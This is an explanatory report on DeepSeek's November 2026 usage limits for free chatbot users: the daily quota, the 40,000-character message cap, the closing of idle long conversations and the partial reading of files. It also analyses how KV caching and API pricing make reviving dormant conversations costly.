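# DeepSeek's limits on free users, November 2026

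## DeepSeek's free chatbot before November 2026

In mid-November 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek began limiting use of its free chatbot app and website, telling users in notices that it was short of computing capacity. It set a daily quota, capped single messages at about 40,000 characters and blocked users from resuming long conversations they had left idle, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026).

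### The company and its products

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 and still runs. It develops large language models and publishes the weights (the trained numbers) of its main ones, so other companies can run copies on their own machines. Its chatbot became famous around the Chinese New Year of 2025, but the company made little effort to turn that fame into a consumer business. According to *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026), a report by the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经), Liang told investors at a nearly four-hour meeting in July 2026 that the long-term goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. He dismissed some current commercial opportunities as "sesame seeds" and named computing capacity as the team's constraint.

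DeepSeek had no outside investors until that summer, when it raised about 50 billion yuan (some $7.5 billion). The internet company Tencent invested 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL invested 5 billion. Liang himself put in 20 billion, according to 江 (2026), in *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿*.

Free users (people using the app or website, which had no paid tier) had for some months chosen between modes. A fast mode handled everyday conversation. An expert mode, launched on 8 April 2026, used longer reasoning and web search for harder problems, and an image mode followed on 18 June. DeepSeek merged all three on 10 September, as DoNews' *Deepseek合并快速、专家、识图模式* reported. The company released a new model, V4.1 Flash, on the same day. DoNews did not name the model behind the merged chat, but it was probably V4.1 Flash, because that model handles images as well as text and DeepSeek planned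 to phase out the larger V4 Pro. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes any given piece of text, reducing the computation needed for each reply.

DeepSeek sold the use of both models through its API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. An API customer opens an account on DeepSeek's developer platform, adds money, and receives a key to paste into the program that will send the requests. DeepSeek then deducts a charge based on the amount of text processed. 爱范儿's *告别“服务器繁忙”与长对话限制，这几招让你继续畅用DeepSeek* (2026), a guide for people who had never heard of an API, compared the key to the phone number and password used to log in to the app, though app users get a free allowance and API customers have to buy theirs.

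Customers who paid for the API received the model's replies but not the app, so they had to find or build their own program to use the model. DeepSeek opened the app's web search, file reading, link reading and voice functions to outside developers only on 13 November, two days before the first reports of limits, according to 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026). Free users could not pay for a larger allowance inside the app.

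### Tokens and context

The API charges by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of one. DeepSeek's developer guide, *Token 用量计算*, gives approximate ratios of 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character. The exact count varies by model because each splits text differently, and the API returns the actual count with each reply.

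At those rates, a message of 40,000 Chinese characters is about 24,000 tokens. The same number of English characters, counting spaces, is about 12,000 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words.

The context is all the text a model uses to write a reply, and it is usually much longer than the latest message. A language model has no memory between messages, so it must process the whole conversation so far for each reply. 差评's *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026) centres its explanation of the limits on this point. Suppose a user and the chatbot have exchanged 100,000 Chinese characters over several weeks, and the user now types a two-character greeting. The greeting is one or two tokens long, but the context is about 60,000 tokens. A cap on message length doesn't limit the context, because a conversation can grow to any length through short messages. A free service might therefore want separate rules for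 long messages and long conversations.

### Users and revenue

Coverage of the limits repeatedly cites figures of about 130 million monthly users and more than $1 billion in annualised revenue, nearly all of it from the API. The technology news site IT Home (IT之家) published both figures without a source on 14 November, in *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026).

DeepSeek had 130 million monthly users in June 2026, third among AI apps in China behind ByteDance's Doubao with 382 million and Alibaba's Qwen with 167 million, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). The figures come from QuestMobile, a Chinese market research firm, which published its ranking for the first half of 2026 on 4 August. They were five months old when the limits appeared, and they cover only apps in China, so they probably leave out many people who used DeepSeek's website or lived abroad.

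DeepSeek's total had fallen by 20.3% in a year, the only decline among the top three, according to an October business column, *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考* (财能圈, 2026). That puts the figure for June 2025 at about 163 million. Xsignal, a rival of QuestMobile, counted 139 million DeepSeek users in July 2026, down 15.9% in a single month, according to *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026). That implies an Xsignal figure of about 165 million for June, a quarter more than QuestMobile's. Xsignal's totals for Doubao and Qwen are also higher, so the gap looks like a difference of method. On either count, the free chatbot was losing users in the middle of 2026, so a rush of new ones is not an obvious explanation for what happened in November.

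The revenue figure dates from 24 September, when The Information published *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, which relied on two people with direct knowledge. Liang had given the number at a meeting with investors. The Information reported that revenue had "hit" $1 billion, which became "above" $1 billion as Chinese outlets repeated the story. In the fullest of these Chinese accounts, *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, 张 reports that almost all the money came from API charges and that the chatbot, which was free and had no advertising, earned nothing.

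Annualised revenue is a projection that scales a recent short period up to a year, so it is far from what DeepSeek had actually earned. In August, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* put revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million. That averages about $10 million a month, while $1 billion a year requires $83 million a month. The two figures can both be true if sales climbed very steeply in late summer. A large price rise in August explains some of the climb, and heavier use would have to explain the rest. DeepSeek also lost about 715 million yuan in the first seven months of the year.

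DeepSeek's accounts offer a hint of what the free chatbot cost. The API's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing it) was 82.9%, while 财能圈 gives 44.6% for the company as a whole. If the API brought in almost all the revenue, roughly 180 million yuan ($27 million) of direct costs over seven months came from something other than the API. The chatbot is the likely source, although the column does not break the costs down.

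### Earlier rationing

DeepSeek had run short of capacity before. In early February 2025, soon after its app became famous, it suspended top-ups to API accounts, citing tight server resources. Customers could still spend their existing balances, and top-ups resumed later that month. Free users nominally kept their access, but the chatbot often showed a message that the server was busy.

In May 2026, DeepSeek limited how often free users could repeat a request within a short time and stopped them from uploading files in expert mode, then about a month old. 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported these restrictions in an article of 18 November, *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026), which the portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) republished. The newspaper did not give an exact date or the number of requests allowed. It interpreted the measures as a trial step against people who ran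 automated programs through the free chatbot to avoid paying for the API.

On 1 June DeepSeek permanently cut the API price of V4 Pro to a quarter of its original level. In August it raised prices and made them vary by time of day. The higher rate for V4 Pro took effect on 17 August. Requests sent between 9 a.m. and noon or between 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. cost twice as much as at other times, according to 财能圈, whose column seems to date the change some weeks earlier. The Information reported that customers' costs had risen to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level. Doubling the price for seven hours a day cannot fully explain that increase, so either the off-peak rate also rose or the two reports measured different things.

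Time-of-day pricing is a mild form of rationing. A business that needs a thousand documents summarised by tomorrow can send them in the evening at half the price, which reduces the load on the machines at eleven in the morning. A free chatbot has no price to raise, so its operator can only refuse messages, shorten them or make people wait.

### Were the November limits the first?

The Herald's headline translates as "DeepSeek limits free users for the first time since its founding". The article repeats the claim with the word *jùxī*, roughly "reportedly", but cites no source. In the next paragraph, the Herald acknowledges that, strictly speaking, DeepSeek had changed its policy towards free users before, and describes the restrictions of May. The headline is wrong because those restrictions, a limit on repeated requests and a ban on uploads, were also limits on use.

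The Herald argues that the May measures had a different target. This is fairly convincing for the cap on repeated requests, which someone chatting at normal speed might never notice. It is less convincing for file uploads, because a student who wanted expert mode to read a single PDF lost that function too, without running an automated program. A company short of machines has reason both to stop abuse and to save capacity, and the Herald offered no statement from DeepSeek about its motives in May, so the distinction between the two is the newspaper's own.

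There is no record from before November 2026 of DeepSeek telling users that a lack of computing capacity was its reason for setting a daily limit on ordinary conversation in the app or for closing old conversations. These limits came late by industry standards. The Herald noted that ChatGPT and Grok had begun to cap free conversations in 2025. DeepSeek's app had no subscribers, but Moonshot, another Chinese company, did. In July 2026, short of capacity after launching its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve the existing ones.

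On 14 November IT之家 reported that developers had found a complete set of quota controls in the code of DeepSeek's website, including a message telling users to try again once their allowance had recovered. While open, the page would check each model's remaining allowance every five minutes. Many who read the code took it as preparation for DeepSeek's first paid plan for consumers. The next day, a Sunday, users began to report hitting the limits, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026).

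## What the new limits were and whom they affected

DeepSeek did not announce the limits. Users discovered them through notices that appeared when they tried to send a message or upload a file. Most of what journalists know comes from screenshots of those notices and a few tests of their own. The notices point to five limits: DeepSeek closed long, idle conversations, reduced the maximum message length, set a daily quota, capped the number of messages per conversation, and read only the opening pages of large files.

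### When the limits appeared

Reports differ by a day on when the limits began. IT之家's *算力承压* (2026), published on Monday 16 November, dated the first complaints to "yesterday", 15 November, as did *DeepSeek长对话受限，网友喊话梁文锋* (2026), from the technology site Zhidongxi (智东西). Others, including 21st Century Business Herald, give 16 November, the day the story became news. The phrase "DeepSeek usage allowance has reached its limit" entered the trending list of the social network Weibo that day, according to *DeepSeek“限额”？多名网友反馈收到提示* (2026), from The Paper (澎湃新闻).

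DeepSeek may have introduced some of the limits earlier. Complaints could easily lag behind the change, since users reach the quota only after heavy use and discover that an old conversation is closed only when they return to it. A guide to moving old chats elsewhere, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开始限额了，这里是一份最全“搬家”手册* (2026), reported that complaints about the quota and the message cap built up on 17 November, two days after those about idle conversations. But IT之家 had already reported all three limits before noon on 16 November.

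DeepSeek's public status page showed every service running normally on 16 November (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek被曝收紧App及网页端额度*, 2026), so the company evidently did not consider the limits a fault.

### Idle conversations

DeepSeek stopped accepting new messages in a long conversation once the user had left it inactive for a set time. Several users received a notice that can be translated as "Insufficient computing capacity; long conversations inactive for over 7 days are no longer supported". For others the period was 72 hours. DeepSeek suggested starting a new conversation or exporting the history to another app.

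"No longer supported" sounds permanent, but 凤凰网科技 described conversations under the 72-hour rule as "temporarily unavailable", and Yicai wrote that they could not continue "for the time being". Both were paraphrasing, so the softer wording may be the journalists' own. Neither outlet gave a date for DeepSeek to reopen the conversations.

Users could still open, read and export a closed conversation, so the Herald's article is wrong to refer to "deleting" old conversations. But the chatbot would not reply in a closed conversation, and one user who wanted a summary to paste into a new chat found it was too late to ask for one.

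By then the user also could not restart the period, because that would have required sending a message. The only way to prevent this was to write something in every long conversation before the period ran out. A user with a dozen long conversations under the 72-hour rule would have to write in each one at least every three days. These messages would use up the user's daily quota and DeepSeek's machine time, although they might still cost the company less than reviving a conversation whose stored results had expired.

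DeepSeek did not define "long". On 17 November, 凤凰网科技 found that one of its own conversations from January 2025 still worked, with replies that drew on the earlier exchange. The account may have been exempt, but the conversation may also have been too short to count or been used recently; the outlet mentioned neither its length nor its last use. A Reddit user reported that several conversations had closed while a few stayed open, which is consistent with DeepSeek applying the rule to each conversation separately.

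DeepSeek also did not explain why the period was seven days for some users and three for others. The Syrian newspaper Kassioun wrote in *«ديب سيك» تفرض قيوداً جديدة على مستخدمي النسخة المجانية* (2026) that the period varied by account. This is weak evidence, because the newspaper attributed its description of the limits to DeepSeek, which had published none. The length of the conversation or the user's past activity could also have set the period. Reports of both periods were circulating by 16 November, so DeepSeek probably did not simply replace one with the other after a few days.

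### Long messages

DeepSeek cut the maximum length of a single message to about 40,000 characters. News reports describe this as a reduction but do not give the earlier maximum. Zhidongxi quoted a notice that some users received: "Content too long, please shorten it and try again". Users could trim the text or split it across several messages, with no waiting period.

TechNode specified that the cap was about 40,000 *Chinese* characters, or about 24,000 tokens (12,000 if the same cap applied to English).

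Both amounts are small compared with the context lengths of recent models. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has a context of a million tokens, of which a Chinese message of the maximum length would fill 2.4% and an English one 1.2%. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, had a context of 128,000 tokens, of which the same messages would fill about 19% and 9%. The notices that users posted did not include a context length for the free chat.

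In its account of the cap, the Herald confused the message with the context. Its source, who worked at a Shanghai start-up building agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), believed that DeepSeek had cut the context of a single round of conversation to about 40,000 characters. The source concluded that users could no longer refine a complex task over many rounds, and that ordinary office jobs, such as translating a report or checking a complete set of code, would become impossible in the free chat.

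Suppose a user pastes in a report of 90,000 Chinese characters as three messages of 30,000, each under the cap. When the chatbot answers the third, its context contains the whole report, about 54,000 tokens, plus its own earlier replies. Conversations could grow much longer. 爱范儿 described users who had built up several hundred thousand characters in their chats.

The rule on idle conversations is further evidence against the source's reading. If DeepSeek had cut every context to 40,000 characters, reviving old conversations would take little more computation than answering one long message in a new chat, and the company would have had much less reason to close them.

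The source's argument about the practical effect was stronger. Splitting a document takes more messages, and DeepSeek also limited messages, both per day and per conversation. Someone checking a large program piece by piece could well run out of messages before finishing.

A chatbot company can also shorten the context, so that the user can go on typing but the model no longer receives the earlier part of the conversation. According to the Herald, ChatGPT and Grok now do this to free users when demand is high, without telling them. There were no reports of DeepSeek doing this to conversations in November, although it did something similar with files.

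### Uploaded files

In a test, Zhidongxi uploaded Anthropic's 430-page share prospectus to DeepSeek's chatbot. The chatbot displayed a notice that it could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens because of insufficient computing capacity. It read ten pages, or 2.3% of the document.

DeepSeek probably stopped after ten pages because the file had reached the 10,000-token limit, not because of a malfunction. If reading stops at whichever limit comes first, a file with about 1,000 tokens per page would be cut off after ten pages, and one with half as much text per page would get the full 20. At DeepSeek's ratio for English, 1,000 tokens is about 3,300 characters, which is plausible for a page of dense legal prose. Zhidongxi ran one test with one file and did not explain how it established where the reading had stopped.

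For Chinese documents, the limit on files was much tighter than the limit on messages. The file limit of 10,000 tokens is about 16,700 Chinese characters, and a user could give the chatbot more than twice as much text by pasting it into the message box. For English text the difference was small, with 12,000 tokens allowed in a message and 10,000 in a file.

Kassioun treats 10,000 tokens, or 20 pages, as the same limit as 40,000 characters. That is right for English text by the common rule of thumb of four characters to a token. But the Chinese press reported the cap in Chinese characters, and 40,000 of those come to 24,000 tokens.

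The limit on files was also harder to work around than the cap on messages. Users whose messages were too long knew that the chatbot had received none of the text, but it could still answer questions about a long file using only the opening pages. Someone who overlooked the notice could ask about a risk described on page 200 of the prospectus without knowing that the chatbot had not received that page.

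### The daily quota

Users who reached the daily quota saw a notice that translates as "Because the servers are busy, the usage allowance has reached its limit". Yicai Global reported that some saw it after less than two hours of use.

The notice conflated busy servers, which affect everyone temporarily, with an individual user's allowance. A user who remembered the "server busy" messages of early 2025 might reasonably have tried again after a few minutes, but according to 爱范儿, use resumed only the next day. The message that developers had found in the website's code was clearer because it mentioned only the allowance.

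Only Kassioun reported how long users had to wait, giving figures of up to 17 or 24 hours. A user who ran out at seven in the morning would have waited 17 hours if the allowance was renewed at midnight, but a 24-hour wait would fit better with renewal a day after the user ran out. DeepSeek did not publish the renewal time, and it may have worked differently for different users.

The quota's size and what it counted are also unknown. 爱范儿 described it as a cap on the total number of daily chats; Kassioun left open whether it counted messages or consumption. The difference matters a great deal in long conversations, because the model reprocesses the whole conversation for each reply. Twenty exchanges of 500 tokens each involve about 105,000 tokens in a new conversation and about 1.3 million in one that already contains 60,000 tokens. A quota counted in tokens would therefore run out roughly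 twelve times as fast in the longer conversation, whereas a quota counted in messages would run out at the same rate in both.

A user could run out within two hours under either system. A fast typist can send more than a hundred messages in that time, and a user with a very long conversation could use millions of tokens with far fewer. The reports do not give the number of messages these users had sent or the length of their conversations.

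IT之家 reported, based on the website's code, that a bar would appear above the message box once the allowance ran out. It also reported that the welcome page's text about the allowance would come from DeepSeek's servers, so the company could reword it without releasing a new version of the page. The page also checked the allowance when someone continued a conversation after sharing it, so sharing was probably not a way around the quota. The separate allowances for each model may have been preparation for a later product, since the free chat no longer had separate modes. The code alone is not enough to establish how DeepSeek set the allowance for free users in November.

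### Messages in one conversation

Some users instead saw a notice that they had reached the message limit and should open a new conversation. Unlike users who had exhausted the daily quota, they could continue at once. But the new conversation lacked the context of the old one, so they had to explain again what they were working on or paste in a summary.

Zhidongxi reported this notice without giving the number of messages allowed. The other main reports of 16 and 17 November list only the rule on idle conversations, the message cap and the daily quota. The limit may have been older than the others, and users may have noticed it only when comparing notices that week. It stopped people from keeping a conversation open indefinitely by writing in it every few days.

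### Who felt the limits and who was exempt

These limits applied only to DeepSeek's own app and website. Yicai and The Paper both reported that the API was exempt, and Yicai added that the API had its own limits on requests. A developer could send a text of 60,000 Chinese characters through the API and receive a reply, but the app would refuse the same text. The new limits also did not apply to people who used DeepSeek's models in another company's product, although that company might set its own.

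The effect on free users depended on how they used the chatbot. Someone who asked a few short questions a day and started a new chat each time might not have met any of the limits. Yicai reported that the people with most to lose were those who revised academic papers, organised long documents or kept up role-playing stories over days or weeks. According to Zhidongxi, the seven-day rule affected even people who used the chatbot daily, because role-players often moved between several stories in separate conversations and could leave any one untouched for more than a week.

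The limits did not affect all heavy users equally. Users complained on Reddit as well as Chinese social media, so the rules were not confined to users in China. DeepSeek did not disclose how many accounts it had restricted, and the press did not attempt a survey. Users' screenshots are evidence that the limits existed, but not of what share of DeepSeek's roughly 130 million monthly users reached them.

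### How things stood in early December

DeepSeek had not published the full rules by early December. Free users did not know how large their quota was, which conversations counted as long, or why other users had different deadlines. The company had not announced an end date for the limits either, and there is no record of it easing or tightening them after the first week.

In late November DeepSeek added a panel to its website and to version 2.10.0 of its Android app, showing how many tokens each exchange had used and what it would have cost through the API. The panel also shows how much of the context a conversation has filled, according to *DeepSeek悄然上线资费查询功能，免费午餐要结束了？* (2026) by Tide News (潮新闻), whose reporter tested it on 27 November. This figure helps users with long chats but does not measure use of the daily quota. The chat remained free.

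Reports on the panel repeated the November limits. 财联社's *DeepSeek APP收费信号？* (2026) listed the message cap of about 40,000 characters and the seven-day rule. Huxiu's (虎嗅) *DeepSeek 给免费对话标了价，谁先赚到钱* (2026) described the daily quota as still in place on 28 November. Neither mentioned the 72-hour period. DeepSeek might have dropped it by then, but neither outlet reported retesting the limits, so the omission is weak evidence that it did.

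## Why long and dormant conversations are costly to serve

DeepSeek said in its notices that it closed idle conversations because it lacked computing capacity, as 霞光AI实验室's *免费AI的好日子，到头了？* (2026) reported. The company has not explained why an unused conversation would need any capacity, or confirmed any of the reasons journalists have proposed. The most likely of these is that DeepSeek keeps its earlier processing of a conversation for only a few days. If the user returns after that, the model has to process the whole conversation again to answer a single message.

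### What happens when a user sends a message

The chatbot's software adds the new message to the rest of the conversation and splits the text into tokens. The model then works in two stages. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, a 2025 paper on the hardware demands of language models, calls them prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes this text many tokens at a time. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, and each new token joins the context for the next.

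A model passes text through a stack of layers in order. In each layer, a step called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, then mixes their values into the token's result.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so they stay the same as more text follows. The system can therefore store them in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them. Without the cache, the model would have to process the full conversation again for every token of its reply. A 500-token reply in a 120,000-token conversation would mean processing about 60 million tokens. With the cache, the model processes the 120,000 tokens once and then processes only each new token.

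### The size of the cache

Under ordinary attention, the size of the cache for each token is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both keys and values. KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value vector.

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a common form of ordinary attention as its baseline, with 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number. This baseline takes 4,096 bytes per layer for each token. V4 Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has 43 layers, so it would need about 176 kB per token with ordinary attention.

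DeepSeek reduced the cache to about 2% of the baseline for a context of a million tokens. In V4, a single entry serves as both key and value, and all the heads in a layer share it. The model also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Layers that merge every four tokens into one entry alternate with layers that merge every 128. Most of the cached numbers take up one byte instead of two. At a million tokens, V4 Flash needs 7% as much cache as V3.2, a DeepSeek model from 2025, and the larger V4 Pro needs 10%.

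V4.1 Flash, which probably runs the free chat, also shares entries between layers. Only four of its 40 layers create entries for the whole conversation. Two others use only recent text, and the rest reuse the four layers' entries. Three of the four create one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth creates one per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes: 256 for 512 half-byte numbers, 32 for scaling factors, and 68 for an index key that helps the model find the entry again. The total is therefore 890 bytes per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model, gives the same figure. DeepSeek's first model needed about 389 kB per token, 437 times as much.

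A conversation of 200,000 Chinese characters is about 120,000 tokens. With the first model's design, the conversation's cache would have taken up nearly 47 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU (the type of chip that runs these models). With V4.1 Flash, the cache takes up about 107 megabytes.

Writing a reply in a long conversation now costs little too. For each new token, a layer of V4.1 Flash selects at most 512 entries from the long-term cache and combines them with the latest 128 tokens. Extending the context from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation for each token of the reply by a quarter. A long conversation in regular use therefore costs fairly little to continue with this model, though longer contexts do bring more computing and caching costs, as Yicai pointed out in explaining the limits.

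Prefill is harder to avoid. V4.1 Flash roughly halves the work by sending most of the input through only the lower 20 layers, so it uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token. It still has to process every input token whose results are not in the cache.

### Keeping the cache on disk

GPU memory is fast but scarce, so DeepSeek also saves caches to disk. It introduced this for API customers in August 2024. DeepSeek (2024) credited the design of its V2 model, which had made the cache small enough to store on cheap disks. The company also wrote that it appeared to be the first provider to use disk caching extensively in an API.

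DeepSeek explains the rules in a developer guide, *Context Caching*. The system compares the start of each request with text it has already processed. If there is a match, called a cache hit, the system fetches the stored results and the model processes only the text that follows. Text without a match is a cache miss. DeepSeek saves the cache at the end of each user message and each reply, so a normal follow-up message reuses the stored results for everything up to the end of the chatbot's last answer.

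The match has to begin with the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on all the text before it. Suppose a user pastes in a contract, asks three questions about it, and then goes back to correct a date on the first page. Everything after the date misses the cache, although hardly any of the text has changed. For the same reason, two conversations with only a middle passage in common cannot share a cache.

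DeepSeek calls the system "best-effort" and does not guarantee a hit. It clears a cache that is no longer in use, usually "within a few hours to a few days". That wording dates from before V4.1 Flash. According to DeepSeek's technical report for the new model, the long-term part of the cache, which covers the whole conversation, lasts at least 72 hours.

The short-term part covers only the latest 128 tokens in each layer. It stays for a few minutes in the servers' main memory, 10% of which DeepSeek reserves for it. When a user returns after an hour, usually the long-term part is still available and the short-term part is gone. Rebuilding the short-term part exactly would mean processing 5,120 tokens again (40 layers times 128). DeepSeek instead uses an approximation that requires processing only 128, and found that this barely affected the quality of the replies. Both numbers are far smaller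 than the 120,000 tokens the model must process when the long-term part is gone too.

### What DeepSeek charges for hits and misses

API customers pay separate rates for input that hits the cache, input that misses it, and output. The table compares these rates for three DeepSeek models. The V4.1 Flash rates come from deepakness's blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells access to AI models, lists the same rates and reports that an update to the model on 17 October did not change them. The V4 Flash rates are from early September and come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The rates for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of early 2025, come from Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

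| Price per million tokens | Cache hit | Cache miss | Output | Miss price as a multiple of hit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, standard rate | $0.14 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 4 |
| V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | 31 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 50 |

Peak rates for V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash are double these. On the September price page, peak hours applied only from Monday to Friday.

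Between R1 and V4.1 Flash, the price of a cache hit fell by 98% and the price of a cache miss by 73%. Because the price of a hit fell further, a user whose cache has expired now costs far more relative to one who has kept the conversation going. When it launched V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) attributed savings for agents to the smaller cache, since cache hits often make up a large share of an agent's running costs.

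The prices are also useful for comparing the costs of different kinds of free use, although they overstate what DeepSeek spends. The API's gross margin was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, which implies that prices were nearly six times the direct costs.

### A "hello" after a week

Suppose a user returns after a week to a conversation of 200,000 Chinese characters, or 120,000 tokens, and types "hello", and the chatbot answers with 50 tokens. The greeting is only a token or two, which is negligible.

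For comparison, the table includes an ordinary turn in the same conversation, with the cache intact. It assumes that the user writes 200 tokens (about 330 Chinese characters) and the chatbot answers with 500 (about 830), since DeepSeek has not published the average length of a turn. Prices are per thousand messages because a single message usually costs a small fraction of a cent.

| Price of 1,000 messages at V4.1 Flash rates | Off-peak | Peak |
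|---|---|---|
| "Hello", cache hit | $0.39 | $0.78 |
| "Hello", cache miss | $18.03 | $36.06 |
| Ordinary turn, cache hit | $0.69 | $1.38 |

On a cache miss, 120,000 tokens cost 1.8 cents at $0.15 per million, and the reply adds almost nothing. The same greeting costs 46 times as much as it would with the cache intact.

差评 (Chaping), the Chinese outlet that defended the limits on 20 November, estimated that such a "hello" put as much load on DeepSeek's servers as 15 to 40 or more ordinary turns. The assumptions above give 26. The result depends mainly on the length of an ordinary reply. The greeting is equivalent to 40 turns if replies are 100 tokens long (a few short sentences), and to 15 if they are about 1,350 tokens. 差评's range therefore covers most everyday conversation, but not turns in which the model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning also counts as output.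 If a turn produces 3,000 tokens in all, the greeting is equivalent to only about eight turns.

The true ratio could also be higher than the prices imply. The charge for the cache hit makes up more than half the price of the ordinary turn. If reading the cache from disk cost DeepSeek nothing, the greeting would cost as much as about 55 ordinary turns.

At R1's prices, by contrast, reviving a conversation of this length would have cost less than four ordinary turns, so a rule against reviving old conversations would have saved much less in early 2025, relative to ordinary use.

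The extra cost also applies only once per return, because the first reply creates a new cache that the next message can use. Someone who comes back and sends 30 ordinary messages costs a little under twice as much to serve as someone who sends the same 30 without having been away. The worst case for DeepSeek is a user who has many long conversations and briefly returns to each about once a week. The role-players who complained about the seven-day rule seem to have used the chatbot in much this way.

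### Caching in DeepSeek's 2025 figures

DeepSeek published figures for all requests from its website, app and API in the 24 hours up to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the figures, the models received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The disk cache already held 342 billion of the input tokens (56.3%). Without it, DeepSeek would have had to process 2.3 times as much input.

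Running the service that day cost $87,072, assuming each GPU rented for $2 an hour, which implies an average of about 1,800 GPUs. If DeepSeek had charged for every token at R1's prices, it would have taken in $562,027. Actual revenue was lower because the website and app were free, and DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1 and offered discounts at night.

The model had an average of 4,989 tokens of context in its cache when it wrote a token. The 200,000-character conversation is 24 times as long, so 差评 chose an extreme case, at least by 2025 standards. Users may well have built up longer conversations since then.

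If one in a thousand of DeepSeek's 130 million monthly users revived a 120,000-token conversation each day, the models would have to process an extra 15.6 billion tokens daily. That is about 6% of the input that missed the cache on that day in 2025, and the share would be smaller now because DeepSeek's traffic has grown a great deal since. At the API's prices, the extra input would be worth between $2,300 and $4,700 a day, which is trivial for a company with annualised revenue of about $1 billion. Unless users revived long conversations much more often than this, the inactivity rule alone can't have relieved DeepSeek's shortage by much.

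### Two explanations of the inactivity rule

Journalists have offered two nearly opposite technical explanations for closing idle conversations. 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily) reported on 16 November that long idle conversations keep occupying scarce GPU memory and, citing an unnamed analysis, that the rule was meant to free that memory for active users. 差评 argued that the cache of an old conversation has probably expired, so the model has to reread the whole conversation if the user returns.

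The newspaper describes the KV cache accurately, but its account of idle conversations does not fit DeepSeek's system. DeepSeek saves caches to disk and clears them when they are no longer being used, so a conversation that has been idle for a week should not be taking up GPU memory. If memory were the problem, the limit would also probably be minutes or hours, because a cache kept in GPU memory for 72 hours would already have done most of the harm.

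A simpler objection is that DeepSeek can free the memory by deleting a conversation's cache without closing the conversation. DeepSeek still has the text, which users can open and export, and the model can rebuild the cache from it when needed. Refusing new messages saves more only if rebuilding the cache takes a lot of computation, which is 差评's explanation.

The time limits in the notices also support 差评's explanation. DeepSeek guarantees the long-term cache of V4.1 Flash for at least 72 hours, and some users lost access to their long conversations after exactly 72 hours. Under that rule, almost every conversation that remained open would still have its cache. Under the seven-day rule, the cache might not survive between the third and seventh days, so DeepSeek would have to accept some misses. 差评 relied on the older wording of "a few hours to a few days", which fits a seven-day limit but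 does not specifically explain a 72-hour one.

This would also explain why the rule applies only to long conversations. A 2,000-token conversation loses its cache too, but reprocessing it costs a sixtieth as much as reprocessing one of 120,000 tokens.

The match could be a coincidence, since three days is a natural choice for any time limit. DeepSeek's caching guide is also about the API, so the free chat might follow separate rules. The 2025 figures make separate rules less likely, because DeepSeek counted the app, the website and the API together when it reported the share of input that hit the disk cache.

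It is harder to explain, on 差评's account, why DeepSeek didn't keep the caches for longer. The caches of a million very long conversations, at 107 megabytes each, would take up 107 terabytes, which does not seem too much for a company of this size. One possible reason is that free conversations compete for disk space with the API, whose customers pay for cache hits. DeepSeek lists disk capacity and the speed of moving data among the main obstacles to lowering its costs. But it has not published how full its disks are or how it divides them between free and paying users.

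### What the message cap and the quota save

The cap on single messages limits another source of cache misses, long pasted texts. A newly pasted text isn't in the cache, so the model has to process all of it. A Chinese message at the cap, about 24,000 tokens, costs at most 0.36 cents to read at the off-peak rate. A paste of 200,000 characters would cost 1.8 cents, as much as reviving a dormant conversation of the same length.

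The cap saves this money only if the user gives up or sends less text. Someone who splits the 200,000 characters into five messages still makes the model process 120,000 new tokens, and the four extra replies and repeated cache hits raise the total cost by about 5%, even if the replies are very short. Spreading the work out may still help, because a server can handle other people's requests between the parts.

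Users can export a conversation closed under the inactivity rule and paste it into a new one. If they paste in all of it, DeepSeek saves nothing. If they write a 2,000-character summary instead, the model processes only 1,200 tokens, 1% of the original. Closing old conversations therefore saves capacity only when users abandon or shorten them.

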